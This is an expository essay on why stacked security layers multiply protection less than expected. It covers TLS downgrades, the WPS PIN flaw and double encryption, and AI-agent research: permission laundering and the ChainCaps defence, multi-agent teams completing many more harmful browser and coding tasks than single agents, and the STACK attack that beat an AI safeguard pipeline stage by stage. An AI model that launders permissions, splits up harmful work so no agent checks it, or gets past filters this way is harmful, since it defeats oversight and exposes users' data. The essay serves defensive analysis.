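Requiring several people to approve an action protects against a deception only if the same deception can't fool all of them. Suppose a payment needs approval from three people, each of whom would wrongly approve a fraudulent payment 1% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then approve one fraud in a million. But suppose an intruder controls the screens where they read the details and makes the fraudulent payment look routine. If each person independently approves 98% of routine payments, all three will approve this one 0.98³ ≈ 94% of the time, without misreading anything on their screens.

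The 1% figure describes how often someone approves a harmful action when looking at that action, so it doesn't apply when the person is looking at something else. A gate that checks one action while a different action takes effect is therefore no better than a missing gate, although it still appears in the table. The defender needs an enforced conjunction, in which a harmful action takes effect only if every layer has approved that same action. If a(1), a(2) and a(3) are the actions the three layers approved and e is the action the system carries out, the system must refuse to act unless a(1) = a(2) = a(3) = e.

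In February 2025, thieves stole funds from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although several people had to sign the transaction. The signers approved a transaction that differed from the one displayed to them. Their signatures must have been valid for the transaction that moved the money, or it could not have gone through, but the people had made up their minds about another one. More signers wouldn't have helped if they had all read the same false display. A display that an intruder can't change along with the others would have given one of them a real chance to object. (Signers who see the right transaction can still make the same mistakes as each other, which is a separate problem.)

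TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has a similar weakness in its opening negotiation. Before a browser and a website can encrypt anything, they have to agree on a protocol version and algorithms. Each is supposed to pick the best option that both support. An attacker who controls the connection between them can tamper with the offers so that they settle for an old option with known flaws. This works even though both sides follow the rule, because each receives a different version of the negotiation.

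These are downgrade attacks. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) classifies fifteen published attacks on TLS and on protocols that use it by the part of the negotiation that the attacker targets, the flaw, the method and the damage. Some of the protocols it discusses, such as SMTP, which carries email, also negotiate whether to use TLS at all, so a downgrade can remove the encryption layer entirely rather than weaken it.

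The fix is to make both sides confirm the entire negotiation. *RFC 8446* (Rescorla, 2018), which first standardised TLS 1.3, uses a "transcript hash", a short fingerprint of the messages exchanged so far. Near the end of the negotiation, each side sends a "Finished" message containing a value computed from that fingerprint and the secret keys they have just agreed on. If someone altered the list of versions in transit, the two sides hold different transcripts and their values don't match. A side that finds a mismatch ends the connection immediately, as explained in *Finished message*, a section of a Packt textbook on TLS. Checking the whole exchange is better than checking only the version number, because the designers don't have to guess which part an attacker will change.

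The check has limits that apply to any scheme of this kind. It depends on secret keys, so if an attacker gets both sides to agree on an option weak enough for the keys to be recovered in time, the attacker can compute matching values too. Data may also travel before the check is complete, as when a returning client sends data with its first message. And a server that still accepts an old version in effect offers another route, protected only by whatever that version provides, which is a good reason to remove old versions altogether. IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, which replaced the 2018 standard in July 2026, forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

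### Permissions that travel with the data

AI agents make it harder to say what "the same action" is, because an agent reaches its result through a series of smaller actions that it chooses along the way. Suppose an agent writing a summary for a company's executives reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to read the spreadsheet and to send email, so a permission check on each step approves all four, even though together they send the salaries outside the company.

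Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering. Every step passes a gate, but no gate checks the combined effect. Their remedy, the enforcement engine that Karunanithi later ran on whole catalogues of tools, attaches to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When a tool combines several inputs, the output gets only the permissions that all the inputs share and that the tool is allowed to pass on:

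permissions of output = (permissions the tool may pass on) ∩ (permissions of input 1) ∩ … ∩ (permissions of input k)

If the salaries may only be displayed to the user, while the web figures may also be emailed or posted, the summary may at most be displayed, because that is the only permission they share. The agent can show the summary to the executive who asked for it, but the attempt to email it fails.

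Taking an intersection can remove permissions but never add them, so a piece of data never has a permission that one of its sources lacked. The software sends data to a destination only if that destination is still on the data's list. Therefore, whenever data gets out in the ordinary way, every source that contributed to it permitted that destination, however many tools the agent used in between.

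Applying the rule to a language model requires caution, because software outside the model can't determine which of the texts the model has read influenced a given sentence. ChainCaps treats all of them as influences and keeps a running list of permissions for everything the model has read. This is strict, because one confidential document restricts everything the agent writes after reading it. Clearing the list between tasks cut wrongful blocks in a set of difficult harmless scenarios from 45% to 20%. For exceptions, ChainCaps accepts a signed, single-use permit tied to one request and the history of its data, so an attacker can't get approval for one message and use it to send another.

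Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 attacks and 26 harmless, with five models and three runs of each task per model. Without ChainCaps, between 25% of attacks (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 68% (with Claude Sonnet 4) succeeded. With it, between 0% and 4.8% succeeded, and the models still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The attack tasks concentrate on dangerous combinations of tools, so the success rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary office use. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks without the intersection rule, the share blocked fell by 17 percentage points, the largest drop from removing any component. ChainCaps also stopped all 14 attacks in a separate exercise with adaptive attackers, though a sample that small is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 19%.

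Most of the attacks that got through took routes that ChainCaps can't check. ChainCaps sits between the agent and its tools, so it can't follow data that the agent writes into a script to run later or passes between programs inside a command shell. Jiang and colleagues suggest inspecting such activity at the operating system or network level.

A second weakness is that the guarantee depends on the written permissions, which may be wrong. In one comparison, ChainCaps applied the same intersection rule to three sets of permission lists. It blocked every attack with lists written by experts, 90.9% with lists written from a checklist, and only 27.3% with naive lists, which also let the agents finish just half of the harmless tasks. Karunanithi's catalogues show how this problem grows with the number of tools, since one wrong list opens a route however good the others are.

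### When nobody checks the whole task

A company can also lose a gate by dividing work among several agents, even if each one can refuse a harmful request. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to single agents and to teams, and found the teams easier to misuse in most of the arrangements they tried.

The clearest results come from tests of GPT-4o, now an old model, on 100 harmful tasks in a web browser. A single agent completed 10% of them. Other tests used a team, in which a coordinator received the request and divided the work among specialists, each limited to some of the browser's functions, such as clicking or filling in forms. Teams with two, three and four specialists completed 38%, 27% and 31% of the harmful tasks. The teams also did slightly better on harmless tasks (95–98%, compared with 93% for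 the single agent), so a company that tested only for usefulness would have preferred them.

Hagag and colleagues explain this as a gap in responsibility. The specialists get instructions like "click this button", which look harmless on their own, and the coordinator divides up the task without judging whether it should be done at all. The figures suggest that the coordinator matters more. The single agent refused 75% of the requests at the planning stage, while coordinators with specialists refused only 40–45%, though they also saw the whole request. When a coordinator handed its plan to a single executor instead, it refused 90–94%, and the team completed only 5% of the harmful tasks, half as many as the agent working alone. So delegating doesn't by itself remove the coordinator's check. Something about preparing work for specialists seems to make the coordinator less likely to check the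 purpose of the work, and the specialists refused too few requests (2–5%) to make up for it.

The effect was even larger on a set of 160 harmful coding requests. Four agents working in sequence, one each for design, coding, review and testing, completed 42.5% of the requests, compared with 9.4% for a single agent. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 84% to 8%. The team included a review agent, but an agent that reviews code for quality won't necessarily stop misuse.

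If the trouble is that no agent considers the whole task, letting all of them see it should help, and it may have helped on the browser tasks. In a team without a coordinator, where every agent knew the goal and shared responsibility for it, the rate of harm on those tasks was 7%, lower than the single agent's. But the same arrangement completed 21% of the harmful coding requests, more than twice the single agent's rate. In teams with a coordinator, showing the specialists everything the rest of the team had done didn't reduce harm on the browser tasks, where the rate went from 31% to 33%. An agent apparently has to treat the whole task as its responsibility, and seeing the record doesn't ensure that it will.

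Models with stronger safety training were much less affected. On the browser tasks, GPT-5.4 never went above 3% in any arrangement and Claude Sonnet 4 never went above 7%, whereas Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% with two specialists. The teams in the study had no dedicated monitors or filters, so the results aren't evidence against the obvious fix, which is to check the original request separately and not let the rest of the team override a refusal.

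### Checks on what the gates rely on

A gate also needs correct information. One design for AI agents hides dangerous tools unless the task requires them and the user has authorised them, but it relies on a "contract" that declares what each tool does. An attacker who falsifies the contract can expose a dangerous tool without persuading the agent of anything. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes ContractGuard, which checks who signed the contract, compares its contents with a trusted copy, and watches whether the tool does anything undeclared when it runs.

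They simulated an attacker who could try 256 combinations of tampering against each of eight dangerous tools. With no protection, with the signature check alone, and with the signature check plus the comparison, the attacker found a combination that always worked on seven of the eight. (The agent could legitimately come to use the eighth.) With all three protections, no combination worked. The worst-case success rate stayed at 100% until the last protection was added and then dropped to zero, which is not how multiplied pass rates behave. The protections mostly stop different kinds of tampering, so the last one closed the only route still open. The result covers only the simulated kinds of tampering and assumes that the attacker can't alter the trusted copy.

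### Where to look for missing gates

Gates tend to be missing in places that people seldom use or don't think of as entrances. Someone checking a system can ask the questions below about each layer and enter a pass rate of 100% wherever nobody can confirm that a gate exists.

- What happens when a user claims to have lost access? Password resets, help desks and restored backups should pass the same layers as a normal login, or layers at least as strict.
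- Which old versions still work? A retired app, an earlier protocol or a previous programming interface may have none of the newer gates.
- Which administrator and maintenance tools run with checks switched off, and has anyone verified those tools as part of the security system?
- What does the system do when a filter crashes, times out or is still starting up? If it lets requests through, an attacker who can overload the filter can remove it.
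- Can stored data return by another route? Text that arrived in an uploaded file may later reach the assistant from its memory, a shared folder or a search index, without passing the input filter again.
- How long does an approval last, and does it lapse when the user's permissions change?
- Can anything edit, translate, reformat or split the request after a gate has approved it? If so, the system needs another check on the final form.
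- Where do the people who approve an action get their description of it, and could one intruder change that description for all of them?
- When several agents or departments share a task, who checks the task as a whole, and can the others carry on after a refusal?
- Can data leave through scripts, scheduled jobs or command shells that the gate can't observe?
- Who can edit the permission lists, tool descriptions and settings that the gates rely on? Each way of changing them is itself a route, and belongs on the map.

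## Checking whether the layers can be broken one at a time

Suppose a search of the map finds no missing gates. Every attack on the company's AI assistant has to pass an input filter, a permission check and an output filter, and each lets through 1% of attacks independently of the others. Multiplying these rates can still underestimate the risk, because an attacker who finds a way past the input filter can reuse it while working on the permission check, and so never has to beat all three layers by luck in the same attempt.

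Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three pass rates. If every attempt starts from scratch and must beat all three gates, it succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃, so the expected number of attempts is

1/(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = 1/(0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 1,000,000

An attacker who can take the gates in turn needs 1/p₁ attempts on average to find a way past the first. Every later attempt uses that way and so reaches the second gate, which takes another 1/p₂ attempts, and then the third takes 1/p₃. The average of a total is the total of the averages:

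1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ = 100 + 100 + 100 = 300

If an attacker must pass three independent 1% gates in the same attempt, success takes a million attempts on average, but if the attacker can break the gates one at a time, it takes only 300. A fourth 1% gate would raise the first figure to a hundred million and the second to 400. The gates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 came to 1,110 attempts rather than a million because the attempts needed for each gate are added, not multiplied, when the gates can be broken separately.

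The attacker needs both separate feedback and saved progress to get the lower figure. An attacker who learns that an attempt passed the first gate, but has to find a new way past it next time, still has to get past all three gates by luck in the same attempt. If a trick would keep beating the first gate but the attacker sees only refusals, they can't tell which of a hundred tricks it was, so it helps them little.

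Many systems fall between the two extremes, because an attacker can reuse the way past some gates and not others. With three 1% gates in a row, and an attacker who can always tell how far an attempt got, the possibilities are:

| Gates whose way past the attacker can reuse | Calculation | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 100 + 100 + 100 | 300 |
| First only | 100 + 100 × 100 | 10,100 |
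| Second only | 100 × (100 + 100) | 20,000 |
| Neither | 100 × 100 × 100 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, the second and third gates together take 200 attempts, but only one attempt in a hundred gets past the first gate to reach them. So if the attacker has to beat a gate again on every attempt, that gate multiplies the number of attempts needed to beat the gates behind it. Otherwise, it only adds the attempts needed to beat it once.

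### A flaw that works every time

Two layers can both have a 1% pass rate but fail in different ways. A tired reviewer might approve one harmful request in a hundred at random, so sending a rejected request again gives it another 1% chance. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text might miss one kind of attack in a hundred. A tester who sends one attack of each kind will measure about 1% for both.

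An attacker needs about a hundred attempts to find a kind of attack that the filter misses. After that, every attack of that kind gets through until somebody fixes the flaw. A thousand successes would therefore take about 1,100 attempts against the filter, compared with about 100,000 against the reviewer. Anyone who learns of the flaw from the first attacker can skip the search.

Most software gates are more like the filter than the reviewer. Their pass rates measure how hard a flaw is to find. An operator should assume that attackers can save their progress unless the design prevents it.

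### A PIN checked in two halves

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Setup in 2007 to make home networks easier to set up. One setup method used an eight-digit PIN, often printed on a label on the router. Anyone who entered the PIN from a nearby device could get the network's password.

Eight digits allow 100,000,000 combinations, but the last digit is a check digit calculated from the other seven, which leaves 10,000,000 possible PINs. At 1.3 seconds per attempt, trying them all would take about 150 days.

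As Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, revealed, it took less than four hours. The router checked the two halves of the PIN separately, and its replies showed which half was wrong. The first half has four free digits, so there are 10,000 possibilities. The second has three free digits and the check digit, so there are 1,000. An attacker who had to get both halves right at once would face 10,000 × 1,000 = 10,000,000 possibilities, but one who could settle the first half before starting on the second needed at most

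10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 attempts

An attacker could guess a router's WPS PIN one half at a time because the router's replies revealed whether each half was correct. The PIN on the label never changed, so the first half stayed correct while the attacker worked on the second. The attack needed at most 11,000 guesses, and about half that on average. *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (CERT Coordination Center, 2011) gave the same maximum the day after the attack was published and advised people to turn WPS off.

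The design makes more sense for a device with a screen that shows a new PIN for every attempt. The replies still reveal which half was wrong, but the PIN has changed by then, so the attacker has to guess all of the next one, with a one in ten million chance each time. Replacing the printed PIN with a fresh one for each attempt therefore moves the protocol from the sum rule to the product rule. Bongard (2014), in *Offline bruteforce attack on WiFi Protected Setup*, judged the protocol secure enough if nobody reuses a PIN, and suspected that its designers added fixed PINs at the last minute for devices without screens. According to Malinen (2012), in *Hands-on*, a mailing-list reply from a developer of Wi-Fi software, an early version of the specification had already described the guessing attack and a way to limit it, which some manufacturers didn't follow.

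Mechanical locks can have a similar weakness. *Cryptology and Physical Security* (Blaze, 2002) showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door in a master-keyed building could work out the master key with a file and a few blank keys, because the lock lets them test the parts of the master key separately. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a pipeline of AI safeguards whose refusals revealed which stage had refused. An attack built for the pipeline succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for an attack that was not built for it.

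### One refusal for every gate

A system can avoid giving attackers separate feedback on each gate by running every gate on every request and returning the same refusal whichever one flags it, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend. If the system stops at the first flag, a quick refusal points to an early gate even when the wording is identical.

TLS shows how hard it is to get the timing right. In one of its older modes, a server receiving a message checked the padding, which fills the message out to a standard length, and then checked whether anyone had tampered with the contents. An attacker who could tell which check had failed could recover the original message by sending many altered ones. *Attack of the week* (2013), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the repairs as "band-aids". The first repair gave both failures the same error message. Researchers then found that servers answered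 sooner after a padding failure because they skipped the second check, so the designers required decryption to take the same time either way.

In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, found that processing times on servers following the standard's advice still differed by a few hundred processor cycles. In its simplest form, their attack needed about eight million connections from the same local network to recover one block of text, so they didn't consider it a significant danger to ordinary users. But it undermined a proof that this part of TLS was secure, because the proof assumed that an attacker couldn't tell why decryption had failed.

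Random delays don't solve the problem, because an attacker can average them out. Suppose the delays vary by about 20 milliseconds. The average of 10,000 replies is uncertain by 20/√10,000 = 0.2 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond difference between two gates is easy to see. AlFardan and Paterson recommended eventually replacing the old mode with methods that encrypt and authenticate together.

Running every gate also costs money. After an AI service's input filter rejects a request, the model must still write an answer that nobody will see, so someone can run up the company's bill by sending junk. An assistant that can send email or move money must also finish all the checks without taking the action, or the attempt to hide a refusal could cause the harm the checks are meant to prevent.

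Unexplained refusals also affect honest users. McKenzie and colleagues set their filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. An employee who can't open a document needs to know whether to ask a manager for permission or remove an odd phrase from the request. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup Specification v2.0.8* (2020) notes that users may make poor security decisions if a device can't explain what went wrong.

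A company that doesn't explain its refusals can still report harmless errors, such as an unreadable file, before any security gate runs. For other failures, it can print a reference number that support staff can look up. But the support desk could then give an attacker the feedback that the refusal left out, so it needs to limit how many refusals it explains to one person. Delaying the explanations isn't enough by itself, because an attacker could send a thousand attempts at once and read all the explanations later.

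### Changing the secret after a failure

A defender can leave the feedback in place but make it useless by changing the parts of the system the attacker has learned about. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) explains that defenders who do this hope the system will have changed by the time an attacker has studied it and prepared an attack.

Changing a single secret after every failed guess only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs. Someone guessing a fixed number between 1 and 10,000,000 can cross off each wrong answer and will need about 5,000,000 guesses on average. If the number changes after every failure, the attacker can't cross anything off, and the average rises to 10,000,000. The benefit is far greater if the attacker could otherwise save partial progress. With the two-part Wi-Fi PIN, changing both halves after each failure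 raises the average from about 5,500 attempts to 10,000,000.

The number of attempts also depends on which half changes. If only the second half changes, an attacker finds the first in about 5,000 attempts and then needs 1,000 more, for a total of about 6,000. If only the first half changes, the attacker has to guess it again to test each value of the second, which takes an average of about 10,000 × 500, or 5,000,000, attempts. A defender who can change only one secret should therefore change the one the attacker has to guess first.

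This remedy needs many possible secrets. Evans and colleagues point out that many programs that place their data at random memory addresses remain open to guessing because they have too few addresses to choose from. They add that an attacker may also find the right address by probing. AI filters are even harder to protect this way. An operator can quickly replace a PIN but can't retrain a filter after every refusal, and a retrained filter may have the same blind spot.

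### Limits on attempts

Many routers did nothing about repeated wrong PINs. Viehböck calculated how long the attack could take if a router paused after a number of failures. The last column gives the corresponding time if the router had checked the whole PIN at once.

| Failures before a pause | Length of pause | Longest attack, halves checked separately | Longest attack, whole PIN checked at once |
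|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 4 hours | 150 days |
| 3 | 1 minute | 2.7 days | 7 years |
| 10 | 1 hour | 46 days | 114 years |
| 5 | 1 hour | 92 days | 229 years |

A pause slows the attack but doesn't change the number of attempts needed. Routers often run for months without attention, so Viehböck thought a determined attacker might still get in. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told the CERT Coordination Center that its routers locked for five minutes after five failures, and that trying every PIN would take only about eight days.

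A lock that stays in place is much stronger. The Wi-Fi Alliance now requires a router with a fixed PIN to lock after at most ten consecutive failures, even if they come from different devices, and to stay locked until the owner intervenes. In ten attempts, an attacker has about one chance in 180,000 of guessing both halves, compared with one in a million if the router checked the whole PIN together. Without a limit on attempts, checking the halves separately cuts the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 900. With the limit, it makes success only 5.5 times as likely, because the attacker has so few attempts in which to use what the replies reveal. If the owner unlocks the router without changing the PIN, though, the attacker can continue from where they stopped.

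Locks also let strangers block legitimate use. One Linksys router that Viehböck tested stopped accepting PINs after between 2 and 150 failures and didn't recover for hours, which he considered a denial of service rather than a protection. The Wi-Fi Alliance's rule limits the damage because the owner can still add ordinary devices to the network while the lock is on. An account that locks completely after ten wrong passwords is worse, because anyone who knows the account name can lock its owner out.

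### Catching the attacker before the last gate

Instead of counting failures, a defender can try to recognise an attacker and exclude them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to exclusion with probability d. Let S be the chance that the attacker ever succeeds. Either the first attempt works, or it fails, the attacker escapes exclusion, and the situation is the same as at the start:

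S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p/(p + (1 − p)d)

An attacker faces three gates, with a 1% chance of beating each gate per attempt and a 1% chance of exclusion after each failure. If the attacker must beat all three at once, p = 0.000001 per attempt, and the chance of succeeding before exclusion is S ≈ 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the attacker can save progress and attack the gates one at a time, p = 0.01 for each gate. The chance of beating one gate before exclusion is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.503, and the chance of beating all three is 0.503³ ≈ 0.127, or about one in eight.

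| Chance of exclusion after each failure | All three gates at once | One gate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

If the chance of being excluded after a failed attempt rises from 1% to 10%, an attacker who must break all the layers at once becomes ten times less likely to succeed, while one who can break them one at a time becomes about 160 times less likely. If every failure leads to exclusion, keeping progress between attempts doesn't help, because nobody gets a second attempt. Better detection therefore helps most in systems whose layers an attacker can break one at a time.

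The same rule would be harsh on honest users. Someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests a year and has 2% of them refused will have 20 refusals. If each refusal carried a 1% risk of exclusion, that person would have an 18% chance of losing the account within a year. A defender has to look for signs that distinguish attacks from bad luck, such as many slight variations on one forbidden request, and an attacker can try to avoid those signs. Blaze noted that someone working out a master key needn't do anything suspicious at the lock.

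### New accounts and offline copies

The calculation assumes that exclusion is permanent. An attacker who can open a new account and keep what they have learned will eventually succeed, so the defense depends on how many accounts that takes. If each failure carries a 1% chance of exclusion, beating the gates one at a time involves about 297 failures and three lost accounts, while beating all three together involves about a million failures and 10,000 lost accounts. If an account costs $5 to set up, the attacker spends about $20 to beat the gates one at a time, including the account that finally succeeds, and about $50,000 to beat them together.

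A limit on each account is therefore weak protection when accounts are easy to replace. The Wi-Fi Alliance avoids the problem by counting failures at the router, no matter who causes them, but a public service with millions of users can't shut everyone out after ten refusals. It can instead tie limits to something harder to replace than an email address, such as a verified identity. It can also check a blocked account's history for attempts that got past the first gate and fix the flaw they used, so that the attacker has to start again with the next account.

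Lockouts after failed guesses don't help if the attacker can test guesses without contacting the system. Bongard found that some routers used predictable random numbers to conceal information about their PINs. After a single exchange with one of these routers, an attacker could test guesses on another computer, so the router had no failed guesses to count. At a million guesses per second, trying all 10,000,000 PINs would take ten seconds. Some other lockouts failed because restarting the router cleared them.

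A copy of an AI filter creates the same difficulty, since its owner can study its mistakes without triggering a limit or losing an account. McKenzie and colleagues still succeeded on 33% of requests when refusals didn't reveal which stage had blocked them, after preparing on their own pipeline, which only resembled the target. Hiding the stage more than halved the success rate in their tests, but it didn't come close to making the layers' difficulties multiply. They advise companies not to release their filters or closely related ones, and not to let outsiders query one filter separately from the rest. Difficulties don't necessarily multiply even when an attacker gets no sign of partial success. For example, encrypting a message twice with different keys can add far less protection than the product of the efforts needed to break each encryption.

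## When added difficulty is proved to multiply, and when it is not

Encrypting a message twice is one of the clearest examples of placing one security layer behind another. An eavesdropper has to undo both encryptions and can't tell when they have undone the first. Cryptographers can also prove theorems about such constructions, which is rarely possible for filters trained on examples. But they have proved that the difficulty multiplies in fewer cases than one might expect.

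### Encrypting twice

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a short block of data. DES, a block cipher that became a US standard in 1977, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. Encrypting a message with one DES key and then encrypting the result with a second, independent key gives 2^56 × 2^56 = 2^112 possible pairs of keys.

An attacker doesn't have to try all those pairs. Suppose the attacker knows one block of the original message, perhaps because every message starts with the same header, and also has its doubly encrypted form. Diffie and Hellman described the shortcut in 1977:

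1. Encrypt the known block with each of the 2^56 possible first keys, and store every result in a table next to its key.
2. Take the doubly encrypted block and decrypt it once with a possible second key.
3. Look for the result in the table. If it is there, the key beside it and the second key under test together explain the known block, so keep the pair as a candidate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other second keys, and test each candidate on another known block.

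The table takes 2^56 encryptions and the search takes at most 2^56 decryptions, so the total is at most 2^57. *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (van Oorschot and Wiener, 1996) gives the average as 1.5 × 2^56, because the search finds the right second key halfway through on average. If 2^57 steps took one day, trying all 2^112 key pairs at the same rate would take about 100 trillion years.

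Most candidate key pairs match only by chance. A DES block has 64 bits, so a wrong pair agrees in the middle with probability 1/2^64, and 2^112 pairs produce about 2^48 false matches. Testing the candidates on another known block reduces the expected number of false matches to 2^48/2^64, or 1/65,536, so the attacker can be almost sure that the surviving pair is right.

The Wi-Fi router confirmed half of the PIN on its own, so an attacker could guess the two halves separately. Double encryption gives no such feedback, but an attacker who knows a plaintext and its ciphertext can encrypt forwards from one, decrypt backwards from the other, and look for a match in the middle. This lets the attacker search for the two keys separately too.

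But the attack needs a table of 2^56 entries, which at 15 bytes each (8 for the block and 7 for the key) fills about a million terabytes. An attacker with room for only w entries can split the first keys into batches and repeat the search for each batch, which takes about 2^111/w steps. With 2^40 entries, or about 16 terabytes, that is 2^71 steps. Van Oorschot and Wiener found a better method, which stores only occasional points from long chains of calculations and would take about 7 × 2^64 steps with the same memory. They estimated that a $10 million machine could use it to find a pair of DES keys in four years, and concluded that double DES offers 17 more bits of security than single DES, a factor of about 131,000. With unlimited memory, the second key adds about one bit, compared with the 56 it would add under the product rule.

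A second key also helps against an attacker who can't complete the full attack. *Security Amplification by Composition* (Aiello, Bellare and colleagues, 1998) analyzes an ideal cipher, in which every key scrambles blocks in its own completely random way. An attacker who makes t calculations with such a cipher has at most a t/2^56 chance of breaking single encryption and at most a (t/2^56)² chance of breaking double encryption. With 2^45 calculations, the second key lowers this limit from 1 in 2,048 to about 1 in 4 million. But both limits reach 1 at t = 2^56, and the number of calculations needed for near-certain success stays about the same. A tester who can make far fewer calculations would see only the multiplied chances, and could easily conclude that the work needed for a near-certain break had multiplied too.

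### A third encryption

With three independent keys, a meet-in-the-middle attack has to put two of them on the same side, and those two have 2^112 combinations. This suggests that triple encryption is much stronger, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer attack. Bellare and Rogaway (2006), in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, set out to prove that any attack needs at least a certain amount of work.

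They also assumed an ideal cipher. The attacker can compute with it and gets access to a box that contains either triple encryption under secret keys or an unrelated random scrambling. The attacker's advantage at telling these apart ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right.

| Number of encryptions | Possible combinations of keys | Calculations needed for an advantage of one half |
|---|---|---|
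| One | 2^56 | 2^55 |
| Two | 2^112 | 2^55.5 |
| Three | 2^168 | more than 2^78.5 |

The second encryption raises the attacker's work by a factor of about 1.4, and the third by a factor of at least 8 million. So one extra layer can add almost no security even when the next layer of the same kind adds a lot. The bound of 2^78.5 is still far below the product, 2^168. The best attack that Bellare and Rogaway knew of needs around 2^90 calculations and an enormous amount of time and memory, so the true figure in their model is also far below the product.

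Their proof contained mistakes. Gaži and Maurer (2009), in *Cascade Encryption Revisited*, found and repaired them, and recovered nearly the same bound. They also showed that five encryptions are secure up to about 2^83 calculations, compared with 2^78 for three, so two more layers raise the guaranteed work by a factor of about 32. As the chain gets longer, their bound levels off at very roughly 2^88. (Only ciphers whose keys are shorter than their blocks, as in DES, get this improvement from their proof.)

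All these results assume an ideal cipher, which no real cipher is. Aiello and colleagues note that they haven't proved double DES secure, since an attacker might exploit DES's internal structure. Proving such results without this assumption would be extremely hard. *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers* (Even and Goldreich, 1984) shows that a proof that the work of breaking a chain of ciphers grows faster than every fixed power of the chain's length would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem.

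### As strong as the strongest cipher

A weaker goal than multiplication is for a chain of different ciphers to be as strong as its strongest cipher. Even and Goldreich gave a simple argument that a chain meets this goal. Suppose an attacker has a program that breaks a chain of two ciphers, and wants to break only the second. The attacker can choose a key for the first cipher and run the program on the second cipher's output as if it came from the whole chain. The program returns the chain's original message, and encrypting that message with the first cipher and the chosen key gives the second cipher's input. A similar method works against the first cipher. A program that breaks the chain would therefore break each of its ciphers, including the strongest.

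Maurer and Massey (1993) showed in *Cascade Ciphers* that the argument holds only if attackers can't use what they know about which messages are likely. Most successful attacks in the history of cryptography have used that knowledge. The paper's counterexample has an alphabet of four letters and two ciphers, each with two equally likely keys.

| Cipher and key | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes | D becomes |
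|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cipher, key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| First cipher, key 1 | C | D | B | A |
| Second cipher, key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| Second cipher, key 1 | D | C | A | B |

Suppose the sender only uses the letters A and B. The first cipher is then useless, because it turns A into C and B into D under either key. The second cipher is perfect on its own, because A and B are each equally likely to become C or D, so an eavesdropper learns nothing. But when the sender uses the first cipher and then the second, A becomes C and then A again, and B becomes D and then B again, so the eavesdropper can read the message.

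The second cipher protects As and Bs perfectly, but the first cipher passes it only Cs and Ds. Something similar could happen in an AI service. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in the user's own words, and the company adds an earlier layer that translates or summarises each request. The model might recognise far fewer of the rewritten requests as harmful. The strictest gate's pass rate therefore limits an attacker's success only if that rate holds for the inputs that reach the gate.

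Maurer and Massey proved that a chain of ciphers is at least as hard to break as its first cipher. An attacker who had every key except the first could strip off the later ciphers, but would still have to break the first. The other keys wouldn't help with that, because the sender chose them independently. Breaking the chain without those keys can't be any easier, because an attacker who has them can always ignore them.

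The proof depends on independent keys. One common kind of cipher adds a secret sequence of bits to the message, and adding the same sequence again restores the original. Using it twice with the same key therefore undoes the encryption. With independent keys, the order of two such ciphers doesn't matter, so either can count as the first, and the chain is at least as strong as the stronger cipher. Maurer and Massey consider it a reasonable conjecture that the chain is usually much stronger than either cipher, but they could prove only that it is no weaker.

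### Joining two fingerprints

A hash function turns a message of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, such as 160 bits. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same fingerprint, and it could let a forger swap one document for another after somebody has signed it. Finding a collision among n-bit fingerprints takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, or 2^80 for 160 bits, because a modest number of messages forms a very large number of pairs.

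A cautious designer could compute two different 160-bit fingerprints and join them. Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint would take about 2^80 attempts for each ideal 160-bit fingerprint alone, and about 2^160, the product, for an ideal 320-bit fingerprint. Joux (2004), in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions. Application to Cascaded Constructions*, describes the hope that joined fingerprints come close to this product as cryptographic folklore and shows that it is wrong for the usual kind of hash function.

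Most hash functions of the time were iterated, meaning they read a message block by block and carried only a short running value from one block to the next. If the first function is iterated, the attacker can use about 2^80 attempts to find two opening blocks that lead to the same running value. Another 2^80 attempts produce two second blocks that also lead to a common value. The attacker can combine either first block with either second block, which makes four messages with the same fingerprint. Each further pair of blocks takes another 2^80 attempts but doubles the number of messages.

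After 80 pairs, the attacker has 2^80 messages that share a fingerprint under the first function. That is enough to expect two of them to share one under the second function as well. The total is about

80 × 2^80 + 2^80 = 81 × 2^80 ≈ 2^86

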